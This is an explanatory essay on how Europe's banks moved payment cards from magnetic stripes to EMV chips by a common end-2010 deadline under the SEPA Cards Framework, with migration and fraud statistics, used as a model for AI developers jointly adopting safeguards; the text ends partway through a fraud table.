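# The European chip-card deadline as a model for a joint upgrade of AI safeguards

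## Card payments, chip cards and the problem of upgrading together

The European chip-card deadline was a commitment by Europe's banks to move payment cards from the magnetic stripe to the computer chip by a common date. The banks made this commitment through their self-regulatory body, the European Payments Council (EPC), which adopted the SEPA Cards Framework in September 2005. SEPA is the Single Euro Payments Area, the group of countries that share rules for payments in euros. All cards in circulation there had to comply with the framework by the end of 2010, according to The Global Treasurer's *The SEPA Cards Framework*.

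Companies that build the most capable AI models could similarly agree on stronger safeguards and all adopt them by the same day. The banks needed a common date because of how card payments work, and whether the design would suit AI safeguards depends on that reason.

### From the shop to the bank and back

Suppose a customer buys a pair of shoes for €40 with a card from a bank, the issuer. A different bank or processing firm, the acquirer, handles card payments for the shop under contract. When the customer puts the card into the terminal, the terminal reads the card's data, adds the price and the shop's identity, and sends all of this to the acquirer. The acquirer passes it to the card scheme, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money, that the card appears genuine, and that the purchase does not look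 unusual for the customer. Its approval or refusal travels back along the same path. If the issuer approves the purchase, it pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the shop.

The card scheme in this arrangement writes the rules that bind the issuers, which provide cards, and the acquirers, which sign up shops, as Banco de España's *What's behind a card payment?* (2025) explains. It does neither job itself, although American Express is an exception and can be scheme, issuer and acquirer at once. So the shoe shop deals with its acquirer, the customer deals with the issuer, and the scheme's rules connect the two sides. An issuer has no direct way to make the shop buy a better terminal.

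### Why a stripe is easy to copy and a chip is not

A magnetic stripe holds the account number, the cardholder's name, the expiry date and a verification code. The issuer computes the code with a secret key when it makes the card, and checks at each payment that the code matches the account number and expiry date. A thief without the key can't create a valid code, but can copy an existing one, and the copy will work because the code is the same at every payment.

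Copying a magnetic-stripe card takes little skill. The stripe holds its data in plain text (Krebs on Security, 2020), and a reader hidden in a card slot, or malicious software in a terminal, can record them. The thief then writes the data onto any other card with a stripe. *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* (Sullivan, 2013) notes that prepaid gift cards work well for this because they carry no cardholder's name. If the payment needs a PIN, a small camera or a doctored keypad can capture it.

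A chip card holds a secret key that it shares only with the issuer. At each payment, the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a number that is supposed to be unpredictable. The chip uses the key to compute a short code from these and a counter that goes up by one every time. The issuer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key, checks that the codes match, and refuses any counter value it has seen before. A thief who records the whole exchange therefore gets only a code for a payment that has already happened. Producing the next code would require the key, which the chip's hardware is designed to protect. The PIN is a separate protection for when the card itself is stolen rather than copied.

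The technical standard for chip cards is EMV, named after its creators, Europay, Mastercard and Visa. It has had weaknesses. In *Chip and Skim*, Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012) found cash machines whose "unpredictable" numbers were easy to predict. A criminal with brief access to a card could get codes from the chip in advance and use them later at such a machine. The chip worked correctly in that attack, and the fault lay in equipment that belonged to somebody else.

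### One bank's upgrade does little alone

Suppose the shoe buyer's bank goes first and sends every customer a chip card, but the shop's terminal still reads only stripes. A fresh code requires both a chip card and a chip terminal, so the payment still uses the stripe and is as easy to copy as before. The bank has paid for chips that go unused. A shop that goes first does no better, because its customers' cards have no chips for the new terminal to read.

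A month before new rules on fraud losses took effect, Cluckey (2015) wrote in *The chicken, the egg and the chip card* that American banks and shops had spent two years in this position. A small bank might pay five dollars or more for each chip card, then have to replace the cards when a retailer that had not yet upgraded leaked their data. Or it could keep its old cards and absorb the fraud until the shops upgraded.

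Old equipment elsewhere also weakens the upgrade for those who have completed it. Issuers kept the stripe on their chip cards so that customers could still pay at older terminals. Britain rolled out chip and PIN between 2003 and 2006, but losses on counterfeit cards then rose from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008, because criminals copied the stripes of chip cards and used the copies wherever stripes still worked, often abroad. Sullivan attributes the later fall in losses partly to the growing number of shops and cash machines on the European mainland that had converted to chips. Bond and colleagues put more weight on changes in Britain, including better fraud detection by the banks and fewer cash machines that accepted a stripe in place of a chip. On either account, a British bank's chip cards gave less protection while other people's machines still accepted stripes.

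Even a modern terminal can accept a counterfeit card. In a 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Fumiko Hayashi describes counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. When the terminal fails to read the chip, it reads the magnetic stripe instead. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025) that most payment cards still had a stripe that year.

*The Economics of Retail Payments Security* (Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, 2015) calls this kind of security a jointly produced good, because its strength depends on everyone's efforts and what each party's effort achieves depends on the efforts of the rest. The paper describes two ways this can go wrong. Each side may wait for the other when a technology needs adoption on both sides, or a party may free-ride when several defences overlap, skipping its own and relying on those of others. The difference between waiting and free-riding matters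 a good deal when the parties are AI companies.

### What AI developers would be upgrading

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists all five, along with the processor maker Nvidia, as parties to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

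Here, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk of a model being stolen, misused or acting outside its permitted limits. Most safeguards fall into four kinds.

- **Protection of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A developer might cap how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, so that copying the file would take weeks and set off an alarm.
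- **Limits on misuse.** A filter reads what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks instructions for growing a dangerous virus.
- **Monitoring of agents.** An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a company's computer systems. A monitoring program checks each command before it runs, and holds one that would delete the company's backups until a person has approved it.
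- **Testing before release.** Staff give a new model a simulated company network and see whether it can break in. If it can, they restrict the model or delay it.

Technically, these safeguards don't depend on other companies in the way a chip card depends on a terminal, so the comparison with cards is weaker than it first looks. A filter blocks harmful requests from its first day even if no other company has one. A cap on outgoing data protects a developer's model file whatever happens at a rival's data centre.

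A user whom one model refuses can try a competitor's, so a filter that only some companies have gives the public less protection, much as British chip cards gave less protection while foreign machines accepted magnetic stripes. A company that spends two months on tests may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. The incentive to act alone probably varies by safeguard. Protecting the model's weights guards the developer's own most valuable property, so it has a reason to do that whatever its rivals do, while a filter against instructions for making viruses mainly protects other people.

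### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of such situations.

In an assurance game, each party prefers to act if it expects the others to act. The traditional story is of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other goes after a hare gets nothing, so a cautious hunter may settle for the hare. Hayashi and colleagues apply the story to payment security, where one technology is better but works only if both sides adopt it, while a weaker one works alone. Everyone adopting the better technology is a stable result, since nobody gains by dropping out. Everyone staying with the weaker one is also stable, and parties that lack confidence in each other may stay there.

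In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by holding back whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all acted. Hayashi and colleagues give an example, although they call it a chicken-and-egg problem. Two online shops are considering an extra password at checkout, which would reduce fraud for both but annoy customers, some of whom would leave for a rival that does not ask for it. One study they cite found that over 40 percent of American purchases with the extra step ended in an abandoned cart. A shop that adds the password loses sales if its rival has none, and a shop that leaves it out wins sales if its rival has one. Each shop therefore does better by leaving it out, and both end up with more fraud than if they had both added it. Being certain that the rival will add the password does not solve the problem, because that is when a shop gains most by leaving it out.

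In an assurance game, a common date may be nearly all the parties need. Each party knows when the others will move and spends less time paying for equipment that nobody else can use. Once most parties believe the date will hold, keeping to it is in their own interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party knows from the same date when its rivals will be at a disadvantage. Something else, such as a fine, a lost contract or a bill for the damage, has to make holding back less attractive from that date.

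Card payments fit the assurance game only in part, so the contrast with AI is not simple. The chip's need for a terminal points to an assurance game, and the banks were probably in one among themselves, since each bank's chip cards gave shops another reason to convert. But Hayashi and colleagues model the United States at a time when issuers bore most losses from copied cards, and in that model a shop never buys a chip terminal, whatever the banks do, because the saving goes to someone else. Even a firm promise that every bank would issue chip cards by a certain day would not have given shops a reason to buy terminals.

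For AI the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition may drive developers into a race to the bottom, and cites the concern in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe move has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. The game is a dilemma only because the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Without that risk, two reckless players would do better than two careful ones. The experimenters chose those payoffs, and real companies may face others.

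*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that the size of the risk is decisive. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI when a disaster would end the profits of both. Racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone) when the danger is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, both patterns are equilibria, and the firms are in something close to an assurance game. The paper studies the speed of development, so its result applies to safeguards only by analogy, but it suggests that the same companies could be in different games at different levels of danger, or for different safeguards.

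Did banks delay the move to chip cards because they doubted that other banks would upgrade, or because of costs that a deadline could not reduce? If frontier AI developers set a date for adopting a stronger safeguard, would each want to meet it once it believed the others would?

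## What the European banks agreed, and how far it bound them

In May 2002, 42 banks and several banking associations promised that by the end of 2010 a payment anywhere in the euro area would work like a domestic one. In September 2005 the EPC applied that date to cards in the SEPA Cards Framework. The EPC left each bank responsible for keeping the promise and did not act as a regulator. The main cost of being late came from Visa and Mastercard, whose rules charged fraud losses to whoever had not adopted the chip.

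### Where the end-2010 date came from

Euro notes and coins came into use on 1 January 2002, but bank transfers, direct debits and card payments still ran on separate national systems. Sending money across a border cost much more than sending it within one country. In December 2001 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted a regulation that made banks charge the same for both. According to American Banker's *SEPA Goes Live*, a "rising tide" of European Commission rules at the start of the decade pushed the banks to organise their own programme.

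The banks set out that programme in a White Paper in May 2002. The 42 banks, the Euro Banking Association and three credit-sector associations signed it, according to the Eurosystem's *Towards a single euro payments area* (2004). (The Eurosystem is the European Central Bank, or ECB, and the national central banks of the euro countries.) The signatories promised a full migration to SEPA by the end of 2010, and in June 2002 the banks founded the EPC to carry it out.

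The deadline for chip cards comes from the Framework, which required every general-purpose card in circulation to comply by the end of 2010 and made compliance depend on the EMV chip. Store cards and loyalty cards were exempt. The banks had picked 2010 three years earlier in the White Paper, but that date covered payments in general. Mercator Advisory Group's *Countdown To SEPA* (2006) describes the same card obligation as falling due at the beginning of 2011.

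The 2010 date did not come from the EPC's group on card fraud. In a September 2004 speech, *Card payments and the European financial integration*, Gertrude Tumpel-Gugerell (2004), a member of the ECB's executive board, called this group the "Card Fraud prevention task force" but did not connect it with the 2010 date, which was by then more than two years old. The ECB attended meetings of the task force and of the EPC's Cards Working Group as an observer.

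The EPC's plenary also passed two resolutions on fraud: "Preventing and fighting fraud across Europe", in December 2003, and "Preventing Card Fraud in the new SEPA environment", in March 2007, according to the European Commission's *Report on fraud regarding non cash means of payments in the EU* (2008). The second covered counterfeit cards at European terminals, card-not-present fraud (in payments made online, by phone or by post) and the collection of fraud statistics. The Framework obliged any card scheme that adhered to it to support fraud prevention in line with these resolutions. But their language was mild. The Commission writes that the EPC "recommended" EMV, and that it recommended that banks check the security code on the back of the card in online payments from January 2008. Years later Benoît Cœuré, also of the ECB, complained that the EPC "has not engaged thoroughly with this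 important task", as PYMNTS's *ECB Wants To Speed Up SEPA For Cards* reported.

The Framework's main purpose was to let a card from one country work in every other, rather than to reduce fraud. It adopted EMV mainly so that any card could communicate with any terminal, and better security came with that. Europe's banks agreed in 2005 to merge their national card markets, and the safeguard was part of the equipment they needed. They had not set out to agree on a safeguard and a date for it.

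### Who took part and what they had to do

The EPC's members are banks, national banking communities and payment institutions. AALEP's *About the European Payment Council (EPC)* reports that more than 360 professionals work on its programme. By 2004 banks from 28 countries were taking part, although only 12 countries used the euro. This worried the Eurosystem, which asked the EPC to ensure that banks outside the euro area could not join with a minority of banks inside it to outvote the majority there.

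Most banks had no seat of their own and were represented by associations. The euro countries alone had 6,000 to 7,000 banks, but only 42 banks signed the White Paper. The Framework reached the others largely through their card schemes. The European Central Bank's *The Eurosystem's view of a "SEPA for cards"* (2006) says the banks had committed themselves to the Framework "as members of card schemes", so a small savings bank could come under the commitment without having signed it.

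The Framework required issuers to offer their customers compliant cards from January 2008 and to have no other general-purpose cards in circulation by the end of 2010. In 2004 the Eurosystem proposed the January 2008 date and the banks agreed, according to the European Central Bank's *Towards a Single Euro Payments Area* (2006).

Acquirers had to make sure that the shops they served could take compliant cards, and banks had to do the same for their own cash machines. All banks also committed to promoting the Framework in their national banking community and in the card schemes and standards bodies they belonged to. This last duty was perhaps the most useful, since a bank on the board of a card scheme could help turn a general principle into a rule of that scheme.

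The card schemes had more to change. Each had to admit banks from any SEPA country on the same published terms, under a single licence for the whole area. A bank could choose to issue cards only, or to serve shops only. A scheme also had to separate its management from the business of processing payments, so that it could no longer force banks to use its own processing company. A national scheme could comply in any of three ways:

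- close down and leave its cards to an international scheme such as Visa or Mastercard, which the banks of Belgium and Finland had decided on by late 2006;
- expand across the euro area, alone or in an alliance with other national schemes;
- put an international brand on its cards next to its own, so that the card used the national network at home and the international one abroad.

Many schemes and banks preferred the third option because most national cards already carried two brands. The European Central Bank remarked that this option made it relatively easy to declare compliance, and The Global Treasurer predicted that French customers would hardly notice a change. For banks whose cards already carried two brands, the chip was probably the most expensive part of the Framework, and they had to do little to meet the rest.

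Accounts differ on how far the end-2010 date extended beyond the cards. Cards&Payments' *One More Headache For European Banks* (2008) also applies it to terminals, cash machines and the messages between acquirers and issuers. *SEPA Goes Live* reports that there was no formal deadline for the common standards on terminals and messages. The uncertainty mattered because shops owned many of the terminals and were not members of the EPC. Banks could replace their own cards by a given day, but they could only persuade or pay shops to replace their terminals.

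According to Electronic Payments International, version 2.1 of the Framework, which the EPC approved in December 2009, was the first to set detailed rules for companies that act as scheme, issuer and acquirer at once, as American Express can. Those that licensed no other banks had to meet little more than the technical standards. The EPC also suggested that a central bank or another regulator could exempt the smaller ones. The consultants Godschalk, Krueger and Strauch (2010), in *PaySys SEPA Newsletter*, found it curious that a public body would grant exceptions to rules written by a private one.

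### What happened to a bank that was late

Godschalk and his colleagues read version 2.1 as proof that the EPC did not want to become a regulator. It wrote and monitored rules, and each institution remained responsible for its own compliance. Cards&Payments likewise called the banks' deadlines "voluntary" and "self-imposed". As early as 2004, the Eurosystem told the EPC that good governance would require a way to enforce decisions as well as make them.

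Visa and Mastercard had set 1 January 2005 as the date of their liability shift in Europe. Many banks were going to miss it, and tens of thousands of shop terminals could not yet read a chip. American Banker reported at the start of 2005 that issuers and merchants faced no penalty apart from the shift itself, and that many were willing to take the fraud risk for the time being. A consultant in London said some smaller British issuers had decided to stay with the magnetic stripe and accept liability for any fraud on their cards.

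This evidence concerns the card schemes' date, and the EPC did not adopt the Framework until eight months later. But the Framework seems to have added no penalty. A bank that still had stripe-only cards in January 2011 would have broken a promise to its peers and kept paying for fraud under the schemes' rules much as it had in December.

Version 2.1 did add that after 2010 issuers could decline any payment that did not use the chip, and could decide whether to accept the stripe as a fallback. If the shoe shop's acquirer had never supplied a chip terminal, the shop's customers might have found their cards refused in 2011, and the shop would have had good reason to look for another acquirer. Issuers could therefore put pressure on a late acquirer without any action by the EPC. But the rule only permitted them to decline these payments, and an issuer that did so would also be turning away its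 own customers.

Some deadlines for euro payments were binding. EU law required every bank branch in the euro area to be reachable for the new cross-border direct debit by 1 November 2010, as Finyear's *EPC Annual Report 2009 confirms commitment of European payments industry to SEPA* notes. In the same year the Commission announced that it would propose a regulation with end dates for the old national transfers and direct debits, though not for cards. Hartsink (2010), chairman of the EPC, the banks' own association, welcomed the Commission's willingness to legislate, despite "significant concerns" about the regulation it had in mind.

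The Framework was thus self-regulation, a public promise with a date, and did not by itself bind the banks. Banks kept or broke that promise partly for reasons outside the Framework.

### Three sources of pressure

The EPC's own influence came from publicity and the banks' dealings with one another. It sent the ECB a progress report every quarter, and the Eurosystem expected each country's banks to draw up a national migration plan. If a bank fell behind, its peers and the central banks would see it. This kind of pressure works only while the peers believe in the goal, and early in 2004 some stopped believing in it. Several bankers told the Eurosystem that the transition would cost too much, and some wanted to limit SEPA to cross-border payments so that they could leave their national systems alone.

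The Framework's vagueness weakened the EPC further. The European Central Bank wrote in February 2006 that the text left room for different interpretations, and in November that it was "rather general". The EPC settled some basic questions about what compliance required of banks and card schemes only in 2008, when it published a clarification that the Commission and the ECB welcomed (The Global Treasurer, *EC and ECB Welcome Clarifications on a SEPA-wide Payment Cards Market*, 2008). That was nearly three years after the Framework's adoption and little more than two years before the deadline.

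The card schemes bound their member banks by contract. A bank can't issue a Visa card without accepting Visa's rules, so members could not opt out when Visa and Mastercard announced the liability shift. They could still upgrade late, but lateness would cost them money, which they could weigh against the cost of new cards. The dates varied by country and type of payment. January 2005 applied to cross-border payments within Europe and to domestic payments in Britain, while a Visa executive expected Spain, Italy and Portugal to wait until January 2007 for their domestic payments. The EPC's end-2010 deadline therefore looks like a final date for the stragglers.

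Banks owned most of the national schemes, directly or indirectly, and when the EPC adopted the Framework in 2005 they still owned Visa and Mastercard too. So for much of this period, the banks that made promises in the EPC also owned the networks whose rules gave those promises some force. Mastercard and then Visa sold shares to the public, and in 2008 Claude Brun, the EPC's vice-chairman, told Cards&Payments that the two companies were "no longer in the hands of the bankers", although Visa Europe remained an association of its member banks.

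The public authorities stood behind both. The ECB's Statute allows it to issue regulations on payment systems. Tumpel-Gugerell told the card industry in 2004 that the ECB had never used this power for payments and preferred to act as a "catalyst", but she would not rule out using it in the future. The Eurosystem was blunter in its report that December, telling the wavering bankers that it could not compromise on the final objective, would have to explore other solutions if the EPC failed to deliver, and might support the project with an ECB regulation. It also asked the EPC to reconfirm its commitment to the White Paper. Nine months later the EPC adopted the Framework and kept the 2010 date.

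The authorities kept asking for more than the banks had offered. In November 2006 the European Central Bank (ECB) called for card standards that would be mandatory for the entire market, with clear deadlines and no opt-outs. In its next progress report, the ECB asked the industry to finish those standards by 2008, work out which of them should be compulsory and publish a timetable. The Eurosystem then drew up a questionnaire on SEPA compliance and expected each card scheme to post its answers on its own website by the end of June 2009. According to the terms that the Spanish card scheme ServiRed (2012) published with its answers, a scheme was compliant only if it could answer yes to every applicable question. The industry then made this self-assessment a requirement in version 2.1 of its own Framework.

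The Commission could propose legislation, and the regulation on cross-border charges had already shown the banks that European legislators were prepared to act on payments.

All three pressures operated at once, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed, but the order of events gives some indication. Banks began issuing chip cards in large numbers before the Framework existed. British banks had issued more than 65 million by October 2004, with the liability shift two months away, so the schemes' rules and the banks' own fraud losses probably did most to start the migration. The central banks' warning came as support for the wider project was slipping, and it may have saved the deadline. The EPC turned a patchwork of national plans into one deadline for every card.

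### Why rival banks could agree

Competing banks had agreed on one technical standard and one date. Several circumstances made this easier than it sounds.

The European banks already worked together every day, because when a customer of one bank pays in a shop served by another, each bank relies on the other to follow the card scheme's rules. By 2005 they had cooperated in this way for decades, which had given them shared networks, committees and staff who knew each other. The European Payments Council (EPC) added a single body for making decisions at European level. AI developers have no shared network that every use of their models must pass through, so they would need another way to penalize lateness.

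The banks also had an existing chip-card standard to adopt. EMVCo, which manages the EMV standard, had existed since 1999, and the EPC chose EMV soon after its own foundation in 2002. "They adopted the standard because it's a de facto standard", EMVCo's chairman, Tac Watanabe, told Cards&Payments. French banks had used their own chip system since 1992, and it had nearly eliminated domestic fraud in shops, but in 2003 even they decided to replace it with EMV. Agreement took longer on the parts of the system that EMV did not cover, which shows how much a finished standard helped. At the end of 2008 Europe still had no common way for a terminal to exchange data with an acquirer and no single procedure for certifying terminals. The EPC had only just adopted the first version of a framework for such standards, which the Bundesbank's *SEPA card payments* describes.

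The Framework was probably also easier to agree on because it was general. It set out high-level principles and three routes to compliance, so a bank in almost any position could accept some version of it, and the banks could put off the harder arguments. But this led to the later dispute over what compliance meant.

The banks also had a common interest in moving together. Tumpel-Gugerell urged those that had not yet committed to EMV to do so, arguing that fraud would otherwise concentrate on the shops and countries without protection. Holding out became worse as more of Europe converted, much as in an assurance game.

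But the banks had reasons to hold back besides doubt about other banks. The bankers who wavered in 2004 cited the cost of the transition, which a common date does not lower. Cards&Payments found that banks were still delaying in 2008 because they saw no business case for SEPA. Other participants had told the Eurosystem that SEPA could not succeed on a voluntary basis, and the Eurosystem raised the possibility of a regulation at their request. A bank that was ready to upgrade had good reason to want a rule requiring the others to do the same.

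## What the end-2010 deadline achieved

The banks had promised that every general-purpose card in circulation would have a chip by the end of 2010, but at that date about one card in five in the EU still had no EMV chip, and one shop terminal in ten could not read chip cards. The upgrade continued after the deadline, and the upgrade of terminals was nearly complete by 2015.

### Progress by date

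The table gives the share of cards with an EMV chip and the shares of shop terminals and cash machines that could read it. The last column, joint readiness, is the card share multiplied by the shop-terminal share. It is a rough estimate of how often a randomly chosen card and shop terminal could both use the chip.

| Date | Cards | Shop terminals | Cash machines | Joint readiness in shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
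| 2004 | 18% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| End of 2007 | 60% | 65% | 81% | 39% |
| End of 2008 (EPC figures) | 64% | 71% | 88% | 45% |
| End of 2008 (ECB figures) | 67% | 74% | 91% | 50% |
| End of 2009 | 71% | 80% | 92% | 57% |
| Middle of 2010 | 76% | 85% | 95% | 65% |
| End of 2010 | 81% | 90% | 96% | 73% |
| End of 2011 | 88% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

The 2004 figures come from CTMfile's *Sepa Cards Framework revoked as EMV acceptance almost complete in EU*, which gives one number for terminals and cash machines together. The mid-2010 figures come from the ECB's *Single Euro Payments Area Seventh Progress Report* (2010). The year-end figures come from the ECB's *Report on card fraud* (2012) and *Second report on card fraud* (2013), except for the lower set for 2008, which Hill and Conroy attribute to the EPC. The ECB also used EPC data, and neither source explains the three-point difference.

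Progress was fastest in the year of the deadline. The share of cards with a chip rose by seven percentage points in 2008, four in 2009, ten in 2010 and seven in 2011. For shop terminals, the increases were nine, six, ten and four points. One would expect this acceleration if banks and shops were working towards a date, but it was modest, and nobody can observe how fast the upgrade would have gone without a deadline. Well over half of the cards and terminals were ready three years before the deadline.

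Cards were behind terminals at every date from the end of 2007, even though the banks could not order shops to convert their terminals. One possible reason is that banks prefer to replace a card when it expires. A bank that gave a customer a three-year stripe-only card in 2009, which the Framework still allowed, would have had to replace it early to meet the deadline. Cash machines, which the banks could convert themselves, were the furthest ahead throughout.

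Countries also differed widely from these averages. Electronic Payments International reported that in mid-2009 the euro area was more than two-thirds of the way to full compliance, but that several countries would need "concerted efforts" to finish on time. According to the ECB, only Britain and Luxembourg had reached 100 percent for cards, shop terminals and cash machines by the end of 2010. France and Ireland were within half a percentage point. Spain had converted nearly all its cash machines and 91 percent of its terminals, but only 49 percent of its cards. Poland had converted 80 percent of its terminals but almost none of its cards, and Lithuania 82 percent of its cards but only 45 percent of its terminals. Most domestic payments in both countries therefore still depended on the magnetic stripe.

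The EPC's deadline had little effect on the countries that finished switching to chip cards. Britain and France had both started issuing the cards before the Framework existed. If the deadline made a difference, it was probably in countries that started late.

The banks missed the deadline under the Framework, which covered all cards in circulation. PaySys (2015) describes a narrower declaration, in which issuers undertook not to issue or distribute non-compliant cards from January 2011. A bank could arguably honour that while letting its old cards run until they expired, so whether the banks broke their promise depends partly on which version is used. Under either version, the programme did fairly well at changing equipment across the continent, since joint readiness rose from about 2 percent in 2004 to 73 percent at the deadline.

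The EPC withdrew the Framework on 1 January 2016. By then, CTMfile reported, terminals and cash machines in SEPA accepted chip cards almost everywhere. Claude Brun, who chaired the EPC's Cards Working Group, explained that regulation had made it out of date, particularly an April 2015 EU law on the fees banks charge one another for card payments. Near-completion by 2015 is well documented only for the terminals and cash machines, not for the cards themselves. The ECB's *Fifth report on card fraud* (2018) cites EMVCo statistics that put chip cards at 84.9 percent of the total in Europe in 2016. That is lower than the ECB's own figure for the EU five years earlier, so EMVCo probably counted a different area or a different set of cards.

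The rest of the Framework was less successful. Card schemes declared themselves compliant in self-assessments, but PaySys quotes the European Commission's view in 2015 that integration of the card market was "far from complete". Four years later, the ECB (2019) wrote that there was still no single euro area for cards. Unlike the chip, the goal of an open and competitive European card market had no finished technical standard, and nobody could measure progress towards it by counting compliant cards and terminals.

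### Why fewer payments used the chip than expected

In mid-2010, 76 percent of cards and 85 percent of shop terminals were ready for chip payments. If cards were used at terminals at random, both would be ready in about 65 percent of shop payments (0.76 × 0.85). The ECB found that only 57 percent of shop payments in the euro area used the chip that June.

The two percentages cover different areas, since the 65 percent describes the whole EU, but this probably explains very little of the gap. At the end of 2010, 82 percent of cards in the euro area had chips and 88 percent of terminals could read them. In SEPA as a whole, the figures were 81 and 90 percent. Multiplying each pair gives about 72 percent for the euro area and 73 percent for SEPA.

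Foreign cards account for a little more. The ECB pointed out that some payments came from cards issued in countries that had not started to convert. American visitors' cards, for example, usually had no chip for a terminal to read. The ECB's *Third report on card fraud* (2014) allows a rough estimate of the effect. In 2012, fraud inside SEPA on cards from elsewhere came to €618 million, or 0.63 percent of spending on those cards, so total spending on them must have been about €98 billion. The same calculation for SEPA's own cards gives about €3.5 trillion. Foreign cards therefore made up about 3 percent of the total. If 3 percent of shop payments in 2010 came from cards without chips, the expected share falls from 65 to 63 percent. The estimate is crude because it uses the value of payments in a later year and includes online purchases.

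Differences in how often people use their cards seem to widen the gap. France and Belgium had more than 130 card payments per inhabitant in 2010, and nearly all their cards and terminals were ready by the end of that year. Italy had 35 and Greece 23, and many of their cards still lacked a chip. Because the best-equipped countries included some of the heaviest card users, one would expect the chip's share of payments to be higher than 65 percent.

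Much of the remaining gap may come from the way shops and card networks handled the payments. The ECB counted a transaction as a chip payment only if a chip card was used at a chip terminal and the system processed the transaction with EMV technology. Chip cards still had a magnetic stripe, so a customer could use one at a chip terminal and still make a stripe payment. In one country, which the ECB does not name, the national card scheme had its own security feature for domestic stripe payments. Banks there had less reason to hurry, although the feature gave no protection abroad.

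The gap between joint readiness and chip use later narrowed. The chip's share of shop payments in the euro area rose from about 44 percent in 2008 to about 80 percent at the end of 2011, a year after the deadline, and then levelled out. Joint readiness in the EU was 83 percent at the end of 2011. Counts of cards and terminals alone would have overstated the upgrade's progress.

### The same deadline without a liability shift

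Europe's banks had set themselves the same date for two other kinds of payment. In a credit transfer, the payer tells a bank to send money, as an employer does to pay salaries. In a direct debit, the company that is owed money collects it from the customer's account, as an electricity supplier might. The banks introduced a common European format for credit transfers in January 2008 and one for direct debits in November 2009, and both were supposed to be in general use by December 2010.

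Hardly anyone switched to the new payment formats. In mid-2010 more than 90 percent of credit transfers in the euro area were still in the old national formats, according to PaymentsJournal's *European Central Bank running out of patience with slow migration to SEPA*, and the new format's share of direct debits was well below 1 percent. The ECB concluded in October 2010 that the industry's deadline "will not be met" and that "moral suasion", meaning public encouragement with no legal force, "had limited impact only". In 2009 the Eurosystem had published a list of what it expected from banks, with forms for assessing their own services, but only a few banks had sent any back.

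The ECB gave several reasons for the delay. The economy was weak, and a bank that moved early had to pay for both the old and new systems and gained little until others moved too. Banks also doubted that the date would hold. Simon Newstead of the Royal Bank of Scotland told Electronic Payments International (2010) that the lack of a firm end date was "an excuse in some cases and a genuine justification in others". Newstead added that people planning the investment wanted to know for certain when they would need to make it. The banks had announced a date eight years earlier, but nobody expected the old formats to stop working on that date.

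By 2010 almost everyone involved wanted a law setting a deadline. EU finance ministers had recognised that a deadline would give the market clarity and an incentive, according to The Global Treasurer's *EPC Annual Report 2009 Confirms Commitment to SEPA* (2010). In March the European Parliament asked for a binding date no later than the end of 2012. In June, representatives of banks and their customers publicly supported a legal end date at the first meeting of the SEPA Council, a forum led by the ECB and the Commission. The EPC also called on lawmakers to set one, but warned that the Commission's version would derail the whole project, according to The Paypers' *EPC chair Gerard Hartsink a regulatory intervention by the EC would effectively* (2010).

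The EU adopted the law, Regulation 260/2012, in March 2012. It gave banks and businesses in the euro area until 1 February 2014 to stop using the old formats for credit transfers and direct debits. In January 2014 the Commission proposed allowing six more months because too many payments were still in the old formats, and lawmakers agreed to let banks process them until 1 August. The switch took place more than three and a half years after the banks' own deadline.

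In mid-2010, the chip was used for 57 percent of shop payments, while the new credit transfers made up less than 10 percent of their market and the new direct debits less than 1 percent of theirs. The same industry had promised all three for the same date. An obvious explanation is that only cards had a liability shift. It was in the rules of Visa and Mastercard and, according to the ECB, in the Framework too. The ECB evidently thought the shift had helped, since it recommended another to encourage stronger security for online payments.

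But the upgrades differed in other ways, and the biggest difference was that chips had a head start. In 2010 the ECB said the move to chips had begun more than ten years earlier, whereas the new credit transfers had existed for two and a half years and the new direct debits for less than one. In 2004, when chips had been spreading for several years, joint readiness was only about 2 percent, so at a similar age chips had not clearly done better than the new credit transfers.

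The chip also reduced fraud, a benefit to banks that a new message format didn't offer. Banks could issue chip cards without cutting off customers, because the cards still worked at old terminals. For transfers and direct debits, however, large companies and public agencies had to change how they paid salaries and collected bills, and the ECB complained that they gave this too low a priority.

Comparing countries gives another, equally imperfect test of whether the liability shift sped up the move to chip cards. The shift was due to reach domestic payments in Spain, Italy and Portugal in January 2007, two years later than in Britain. At the end of 2010 every British card had a chip, compared with 84 percent in Portugal, 70 percent in Italy and 49 percent in Spain. Britain's lead fits the idea that the shift helped. But if the 2007 date held, more than half of Spanish cards still had no chip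 after four years under the rule, so the shift alone did not determine how fast banks replaced their cards.

The failure with credit transfers and direct debits is good evidence that a common date and public encouragement were not enough for these banks, even with the central banks' support. It is much weaker evidence about how much the liability shift contributed to the chip's success.

### What happened to fraud

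The ECB's first report on card fraud used data from 24 card schemes, which covered almost the whole market for cards issued in SEPA. It counted fraud on those cards anywhere in the world, regardless of who bore the loss. The table combines its results with those of the later reports. The last column covers fraud with counterfeit cards at shop terminals and cash machines.

| Year | Fraud as a share of card spending | Card-not-present fraud | Share of counterfeit fraud outside SEPA |
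|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.045% | €571 million | 51% |
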